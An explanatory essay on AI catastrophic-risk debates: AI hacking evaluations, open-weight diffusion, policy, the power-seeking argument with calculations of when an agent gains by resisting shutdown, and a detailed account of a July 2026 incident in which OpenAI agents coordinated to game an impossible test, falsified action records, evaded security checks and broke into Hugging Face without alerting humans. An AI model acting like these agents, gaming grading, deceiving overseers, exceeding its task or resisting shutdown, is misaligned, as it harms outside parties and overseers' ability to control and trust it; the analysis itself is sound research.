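The costs and times come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

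In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulation called The Last Ones, according to an earlier report by the AI Security Institute. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, with a way in left open on purpose, and the model still succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. By November two models were succeeding every time on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, which the institute had spent five months building and had expected to remain difficult for much longer.

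Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions, several of which made hacking the network easier. OpenAI's usual safeguards against hacking requests were off. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team watching for intruders, and a real team might notice one within 15 hours. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, though no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

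The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a well-built network once they have a foothold, but weak evidence that they could get in from outside or stay hidden. The weak evidence about getting in is less reassuring than it sounds, because real intruders often get a foothold by tricking an employee. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks it supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

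The price may matter as much as the skill. At $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts, and attackers would need only a few to succeed. They have never been able to hire thousands of experts for that amount.

### How long the ability stays scarce

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets customers who want fuller access for security work. It can do this only because the model runs on computers it controls. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor those users or take the model back.

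In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A long run on The Last Ones, a hacking test, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

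Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has since narrowed the general gap. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported at its launch in October that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on one broad index of ability. Moonshot published the weights in early November. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the model was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, even with spies inside the project.

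The gap in hacking is probably longer than ninety-three days. Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But anyone with enough chips can try to train that ability back in.

Chips still limit who can use such a model. Kimi's 2.8 trillion numbers take up at least 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard disk but not in a home computer's memory. But a criminal group could rent suitable machines, and no inspector would notice. If public-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability between about March and June 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether public models will repeat the large jumps that closed models have made since April.

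### Why harm may come before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. In the chair workshop, with its ten stages of ten minutes each, a machine that does one stage instantly cuts the time per chair from 100 minutes to 90, so the workshop makes 11 percent more chairs. A saboteur who makes one stage ten times slower raises the time to 190 minutes, and output falls by 47 percent. If the saboteur stops the stage, the workshop makes no chairs at all. Large benefits require improving nearly every stage, while an attacker has to damage only one. Jones gives the examples of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

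An attack can also fail at any one of its steps. The Last Ones, a hacking test, has 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 16 on average, enough to get into part of the network but not to reach the target. A biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so an AI model that supplies only the information may not be enough. This protection is strongest where an attack needs physical work. It is weaker in hacking, where the Astra models have now completed every step.

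Economies can also often work around the loss of a single firm. In Jones's model, a weak link is a task rather than a firm, so if hackers shut down one bank, its customers can often use another. The danger is greater when many firms rely on the same product. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital operations around the world. Most of the affected firms recovered within days. A deliberate attack could be harder to undo, but losing computers for a week would still do far less harm than a nuclear war. Hacking would approach that scale only if it led to something that people cannot quickly repair, such as the release of a pathogen.

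### Whether the same skill helps defenders

A nuclear bomb can protect a city from another bomb only by threatening revenge, whereas an AI model that finds a flaw in a program can also help repair it. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this difference in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. For years, automatic tools that anyone can download for free have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. But the tools mostly find flaws, which a skilled person then has to turn into attacks, while the models in the Zero Energy test did both.

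AI is helping defenders find software flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that programmers fixed more than a thousand flaws in Linux, the system that runs much of the internet, in a single month. But a repair protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what was wrong.

Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders will. In Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon explains that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from, and that the attacker loses little if it fails. Defenders have no clear measure of success, and they have to work on systems that people are using. A bad repair can shut down a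 company as thoroughly as an intruder can, so someone has to approve each change. The argument resembles the explanation for AI's rapid progress in mathematics, where a computer can check every answer.

As late as September 2026, attacks had not risen to match the record number of repairs. By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the rise largely to easily obtained hacking software, combined with cheap public-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. So far AI has mostly made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper, and organisations that do the basics well should still be able to stop most of them.

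### Restricting access or building resilience

Governments controlled nuclear weapons mainly by controlling uranium and plutonium. For AI, a similar policy would restrict exports of chips, require a licence to train or release the most capable models, and perhaps ban the publication of their weights. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They want schools, hospitals and power grid operators to use AI to find their own weaknesses. They also want outside experts to be rewarded for reporting flaws.

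Opponents of strict controls object partly because they punish people who have done nothing wrong. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the limits, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. This example suits the opponents' case unusually well because encryption mainly protects its users, while an AI agent that can break into a network is more dangerous to publish.

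Their better argument is that restriction can fail all at once. Nothing in AI corresponds to enriched uranium, rivals can match the best models within months, and one discovery that makes training cheap could make the restrictions useless. A country that had relied on them would then face the danger with weak defences. To prevent this, a government would need ever wider powers over what people may publish and study. In *Locked Down*, Leicht predicts a conflict between security officials, who find it intolerable for AI this powerful to be freely available, and people who find government control of it almost as bad.

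Resilience has the opposite problem, because thousands of organisations have to act and many of them are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at this sort of work. The slow diffusion they predict makes the problem worse, because, as they point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. A hospital that takes five years to replace its records system will be an easy target for most of that time. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Resilience also does little against harm that nobody can recover from, which is the kind that prompts the comparison with nuclear weapons.

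In practice the two policies overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and see export controls on chips as a modest step that gains a few months at most. To guard against biological attacks, they want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to track dangerous materials. These controls closely resemble those on uranium, but they apply to the pathogen's ingredients instead of the AI model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise on public weights, under which the safer a model proves in tests, the more openly its developers release it.

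The main disagreement is over whether governments should let developers publish the weights of models that can do serious damage. A government can lift a delay later but can't reverse publication, so there is a good case for delaying the release of any model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra. But a six-month delay protects a hospital only if someone uses that time to fix the security flaws in its computers.

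## Apes, states and firms: the argument that AI would be a rival agent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) explains how an AI agent that resisted human control would differ from other dangerous technologies by contrasting it with radioactive fallout, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

The usual illustration comes from evolution. About ten million years ago, as Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, recounts, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about logging and hunting. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and asks whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, develops the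 same idea as the "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles*, and Nick Bostrom helped explain why agents with very different aims might all seek power. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People control the fate of the other apes because they think and cooperate better.
2. Companies will build AI agents that do both better than people.
3. Training will give some of these agents lasting aims that nobody intended.
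4. An agent can usually serve its aims better with more resources, and can't serve them at all once someone switches it off.
5. Some agents will therefore seek power over people, and people will permanently lose control.

Ngo is most confident that people will build AI much more intelligent than themselves, and least confident that it will pursue large, long-term goals. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

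### What the critics deny

The comparison with apes is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. An untrained person alone in a forest would probably do worse than a chimpanzee, because human power comes largely from groups, tools and inherited knowledge. Developers also choose how to train an AI model and whether to release it, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. Carlsmith later called the species argument "very far from airtight" in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the comparison, though, because AI agents can also form groups, use tools and pass on what they learn.

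Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will surpass people in the sense the argument depends on. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject the picture of AI as a separate species and call superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They think human power has always come from technology, so an AI agent should be compared with people who have AI of their own. The mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to deny that AI can outthink people in particular fields, but they are weak evidence about skills such as persuading an official or running a business.

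In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that training can instil the wrong aim, but doubts that the error would be large enough to threaten humanity. In one experiment, developers rewarded an agent for having few dry tomato plants in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples rely on very simple systems. Russell imagines a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours, but when Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

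The refusal shows that the model could tell what people would object to. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do in weeks of unsupervised work, since people commit fraud even when they know it is wrong. In July 2026, the month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers during a test.

Agents can also learn to gather resources without being rewarded for it. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Nobody had tried to discourage this, so the experiment doesn't show whether the behaviour would survive training against it.

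### When it pays to resist

Suppose an agent scores 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if people switch it off first. It can tamper with the switch in advance, which lowers its score by c. Let p be the chance that people try to switch it off and q the chance that the tampering works. The agent's expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − p(1 − q) − c if it tampers, because people then stop it only when they try and the tampering has failed. Tampering gives the higher expected score when p × q is greater than c.

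With a 10 percent chance of shutdown and resistance that works half the time, p × q is 0.05, so the agent gains by resisting if it loses less than a twentieth of the task's value by doing so. The agent doesn't need to fear death or dislike people. The same calculation applies even to a robot that fetches coffee, since, in Russell's phrase, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

People can change the result by switching off every agent they catch resisting. Resistance is then worth q − c, and an agent does better by resisting only if this is more than 1 − p. The table shows how often resistance has to work for that to be true when c = 0.02.

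| Chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing | If a failed attempt has no penalty | If a failed attempt means certain shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 4% | 52% |
| 95% | 2% | 7% |

The penalty works very well on an agent that people rarely want to switch off, but badly on one that expects to be switched off anyway. A company that tells a model it will be replaced next week puts it in the second position. Greater ability also makes resistance more attractive, because a more capable agent is likely to succeed more often and lose less in the attempt.

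The cost c can include more than time and effort. Thorstad finds money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that gave some weight to obeying people would have a higher c. So even if power is useful for almost any goal, most agents need not pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. In the example, a scruple worth 0.05 is enough to make the agent accept shutdown. But if finishing the task were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the same scruple would hardly matter. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and thinks nobody has given good reason to expect it.

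Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show in 2021 that most aims favour avoiding shutdown. Their theorem is based on counting. If an agent could end up in any of 100 states, one of which is being switched off, and its ranking of those states were random, being off would come first only one time in 100.

Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states (different ways of counting sheep, for example) that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 10,000 states, the same counting implies that nearly every agent would rather go there than carry on. Either Dreamland solves the shutdown problem, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents do. The second is much more likely, because a sensible agent would treat all those states as roughly the same. Developers also don't choose an agent's aims at random. The theorem makes it plausible that an agent could resist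 shutdown without having a strange aim, but it doesn't show how often training produces such agents.

### When it pays to ask first

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to stop it.

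Suppose the robot plans to clear out an attic. It estimates an 80 percent chance that this will please the owner, which is worth 1, and a 20 percent chance that the boxes contain family letters, which makes clearing them worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, and switching itself off is worth 0. Asking first is worth 0.8, because the owner knows what is in the boxes and will stop the plan only if they contain letters.

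The result is less reassuring if the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who never errs | Asking pays if the owner errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% of the time |
| 98% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 4% of the time |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | never pays |

A robot that is confident enough will overrule a fallible owner, and sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers people whose judgement the robot can't always trust. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what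 the person wants.

The robot's uncertainty may not last, because it grows more confident as it learns from each answer. As it becomes more capable, it may also find that its owner is wrong more often than it is. More importantly, the robot in the game already aims at its owner's good. An agent that cares only about finishing its own task has no reason to stop when its owner objects, and the earlier calculation applies. The game therefore describes an agent worth building but does not show that training can produce one.

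### Earlier rivals

People already live alongside powerful nonhuman agents in the form of states and firms. These outlive their founders, pursue aims that many of their members don't share, and do things that no person could do alone, such as building an airliner. Some have done enormous harm. By 1803 the East India Company had a private army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's own, and ruled much of India for profit.

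But most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 many of them mutinied. The Company lost control of large parts of northern India. The British government crushed the rebellion and took over the Company's territories the following year. Any organisation made up of people runs some risk of this kind, because its members can resign, leak secrets or refuse an order. Carlsmith notes that human abilities limit such organisations and human values guide them, and that neither would be true of a fully automated firm.

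AgentMa's precedent, the long control of coerced populations, is less encouraging than it first appears. Slaveholders were no more intelligent than the people they enslaved. They kept control partly by denying them weapons, and often by banning them from meeting freely or learning to read. Even so, they sometimes lost control. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, about half a million enslaved people outnumbered everyone else by roughly eight to one. They revolted in 1791, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. Unlike the slaveholders, AI companies train their models on much of what people have written, give them tools and let them work in teams.

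Unlike people, AI agents can also be copied. A state needs about twenty years to raise and train a soldier, while a company with enough chips can start a thousand more copies of an agent in minutes. Human conspirators have to find one another and risk betrayal, but copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways. That similarity can also help the people in charge, because they can test one copy thousands of times and learn about all the others.

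Speed matters too. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas chips perform billions of steps. The gap in thinking speed is smaller, because a model needs a vast number of steps to produce each word. But an agent can already do in an hour what takes a person days, so it could do a lot between meetings of a board of directors, which may be a month apart.

Even the worst tyrants, their officials and their children need food, clean water and breathable air. A data centre needs electricity and cooling, and could run in air that would kill people. For now, it also needs people to make its chips, maintain its power supply and replace broken parts. Until robots can do that work, an AI agent that got rid of people would soon stop running. AI in 2026 therefore resembles the old precedents more than AI with capable robots would.

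### Control from outside

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people and organisations can control AI from outside, expect this control to become a growing share of human work. Firms already manage employees whose motives they can't read by limiting what each one can access, keeping records, and requiring a second signature for large payments. Similar limits on an AI agent would make resistance less likely to succeed and more likely to be caught. Narayanan and Kapoor add that companies have a commercial reason to impose such limits, because an AI system that nobody can control is a bad product.

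This reason is strong when customers can see the failure. If an agent keeps deleting files, customers will stop paying for it. The reason is weaker for an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to gain a great deal, because until then it looks like a good product.

Human supervision of AI could become counterproductive, as it did in chess. After Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers in 1998, good teams could beat computers playing alone. As the programs improved, the human partner contributed less and less, until overruling the computer usually made the team play worse. A manager in that position could still veto an AI agent's decisions, but most of the vetoes would be mistakes that lost the firm money.

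Narayanan and Kapoor limit their forecast to a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent. They don't claim that progress will stop there, but they compare predicting what comes next to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Much of the rival-agent argument concerns that later period, so the two sides disagree partly about whether it is safe to wait until then to prepare. That period could come soon if AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect.

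### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control even if every AI system did as it was told. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because their work is needed. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI did the work and staffed the army, governments would lose both of these reasons to treat people well.

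Oil states are a partial precedent. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and political scientists have found that such governments tend to be less accountable to the public. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated workers helped bring about democracy.

Competition could push people out even if nobody wanted it to. A firm whose managers review every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Armies face the same pressure, with more to lose. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution could easily make up for the failure of another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. They might be rich but have little influence. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses would outbid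 them for land and energy until they could no longer afford necessities.

Still, people can keep political power after they stop being economically useful. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered a large oilfield in 1969, and it has remained one. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state needs its citizens' work less. They don't show what would happen if a state didn't need that work at all, because Norway still relies on Norwegians to run its ministries and police its streets.

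Ngo was reluctant to give arguments of this kind much weight in 2020 because few people had examined how structural changes might cause lasting harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* was partly a response to that gap, but it relies on reasoning about incentives and does not estimate how likely or how fast the process is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and similar accounts, saying they all assume uninterrupted AI progress. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, workers still receive 45 percent of national income, so even very rapid automation would leave governments dependent on human work for some time.

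### The dispute of November 2026

Some people think handing power to AI would be wise. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to transfer authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. It also cited a past remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, refusing to use them leads to more deaths.

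Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that many people in AI safety expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would govern more efficiently, but often favours letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wants people to supervise any AI that builds more advanced AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control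 without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft sided with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). All these executives sell AI that does more and more work without supervision, and none would gain from telling voters that AI will rule them.

Amodei's distinction is much clearer for a car than for a ministry. AI could draft a law on disability benefits, sort the applications, look for fraud and hear the appeals. Each is a task, but together they make up most of the ministry's work. If this happened across a government, it would be the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and nobody would have voted to let AI govern.

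It may be more useful to ask whether people could take the work back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have lost every realistic way to reverse it. A city can put drivers back in its taxis as long as enough people still know how to drive. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. People might then keep the legal right to take back control without knowing how to do it.

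### Whether trade and law could keep the peace

Rivals don't have to fight. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* points out that species can live together by each providing something the other needs. It contrasts this with Bostrom's fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant, which probably ends badly for the sparrows.

Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or repair 10 pumps in an hour, while a person can produce one design or repair one pump. The AI system gives up 10 designs for each pump it repairs, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system gives the person five designs for each repair, both gain.

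This gives the AI system a reason to trade, but not necessarily a reason to leave people's property alone. If trading with people is worth 10 to it and their land and electricity are worth 100, it gains more from trading only if seizing the land and electricity would cause it losses of more than 90. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

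Law could make conflict less attractive. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed letting AI systems own property and make enforceable contracts, so that they would have something to lose. In the switch-off example, suppose a contract guaranteed the agent 0.8 after a shutdown, perhaps by having another system finish most of its task. Successful resistance would gain it only 0.2. With a 10 percent chance of shutdown and even odds of success, it would resist only if the drawbacks of resisting came to less than 0.01, compared with 0.05 without the contract. The agent would have to believe the promise, so developers would need a record of keeping such promises before they had to rely on one.

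The harder problem is enforcing the law once AI agents are stronger than people. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and might not want to weaken it by robbing people. But American settlers' property law worked fairly well among the settlers while doing little for the Cherokee, who couldn't enforce it. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land, but in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to leave. To rely on law, people would need to keep some power that AI agents could not easily take from them, such as control of chip factories and power stations, or have other AI systems that would reliably enforce the law on their behalf.

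## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: agents that went beyond their task

The argument about rival agents mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet, but one incident is directly relevant. In July 2026 about 700 agents run by OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test that each was supposed to take alone. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

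*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the break-in. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to reach a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and hand it in as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method. But the ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40 percent of the tasks, the flaw can't be used to reach the flag, so an agent that follows the instructions can't pass.

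OpenAI's agents had already caused trouble. On 26 June one of them gained administrator rights over an internal server, where agents were also leaving messages for one another. They used the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July, which prompted a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests and switched to a new server, and the switch erased the messages. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and within about 20 hours some were exchanging messages again.

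The main message board started that evening, 8 July. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had decided its task was impossible and left a note asking for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. One agent wrote in its reasoning (the notes a model writes to itself as it works), "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

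The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the program. That would have earned full marks, because OpenAI checked only the flag. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly believed there was a second check, which would search the record of their actions for cheating. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the forbidden route. Most of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past this second check.

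About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's work. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents tried to swap the programs in the test for easier ones, while others studied the grading or tried to falsify the record of what they had done. The agents adopted words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid spoiling each other's work. Later, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, they also adopted a way of signing messages. The organisation often worked badly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

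### From cheating to a break-in

The agents sought records of earlier attempts at the test that Hugging Face might hold, because these might show how the grading worked. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to get data from the company's servers without authorization.

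Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects and joined in. The investigators looked at 533 agents active on the board during the attack, and over 90 percent took part, though some only briefly. By early on 12 July the agents had reached private databases and private code. At about 01:30 that morning a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents still had not found a general way to fool the grading they imagined.

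The 90 percent figure applies to agents that had already joined a forbidden message board, usually because their task was impossible. The great majority of the agents OpenAI started never used the board. The figure therefore measures how readily agents follow others once cooperation has begun, and is a poor guide to how an average agent behaves.

### What the agents wrote about their motives

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

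| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the grading program or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computers or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever was there | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program in the test | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Learning about the grading was the main motive for about 60 of the 100. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something they could share.

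The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused because it judged that another agent was doing something malicious. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked on the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to some data, a second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first complied. These concerns seldom changed what the agents did. None alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

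Some agents ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to get information for the group. Grading happened only after an agent had handed in its work and stopped, so no agent could watch its own grading. Agents assigned to recruit volunteers looked for others running out of budget. One volunteer still had a very large budget and hesitated, but concluded that its chances were probably near zero anyway and wrote "Sacrifice rational." Another promised to help, asked for a two-hour delay, and gave in after a recruiter reminded it that it was already poisoned.

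Volunteering was less selfless than it sounds, because many volunteers thought they had already failed and so had little to lose. An agent that expects people to switch it off whatever it does is in the same position. The agent that first proposed the grading experiments backed out of its own experiment when it decided the risk to its score was too high. Still, agents also gave away useful discoveries when they stood to gain nothing.

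Agents often tried to deceive, but people were rarely the target. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, managed to falsify part of it in small experiments. The stated aim was always to fool the automatic grading. Agents also often tried to get around automatic security checks. In one of the clearest attempts to mislead people, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. But a false record misleads the people who use it to supervise agents, even if it was meant only to fool the grading.

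### What the investigators could not establish

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. OpenAI has said agents had used forbidden message boards in training since May and compromised its own systems after 13 July. Both activities were outside the agreed scope of the investigation.

Within those dates the evidence is fairly complete. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which account for a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than they could read in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were running. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to point out that an agent's behaviour was plainly deceptive. Wijk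 and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, and they warn that the results may make the agents look better behaved, or better organised, than they were.

The other 95 percent or so of the agents ran a research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model" and never meant to release. The investigators could not question it because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important without an explanation. One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wants a neutral body with the access and editorial freedom of American air-crash investigators.

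An agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to its motives. In July Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real targets in some similar incidents because it thought they were part of a simulation. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company later regretted "making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Claude had seen considerable evidence that the targets were real, and its reasoning had been biased towards the convenient conclusion. The table of motives records what the agents wrote, so it is good evidence of what they were looking for but weaker evidence of why they ignored their scruples.

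### Rivals, zealots or faulty products

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". Much of it fits the idea of an early rival. The agents worked together against their instructions, and two thirds of those in the sample sought computers or login details for general use. The theory of power-seeking predicts that agents with almost any aim will seek such resources.

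But none of the motives in the table was to stay switched on, escape or harm anyone, and some agents ended their runs willingly. An AI rival with large ambitions would be unlikely to spend five days trying to raise its test score. The agents did share the aim of helping each other, which the test had not given them. Even that may have come from OpenAI, since one researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" unhelpfully treats software like a person. This is a fair objection about motives, but the behaviour is just as hard to control whatever it is called.

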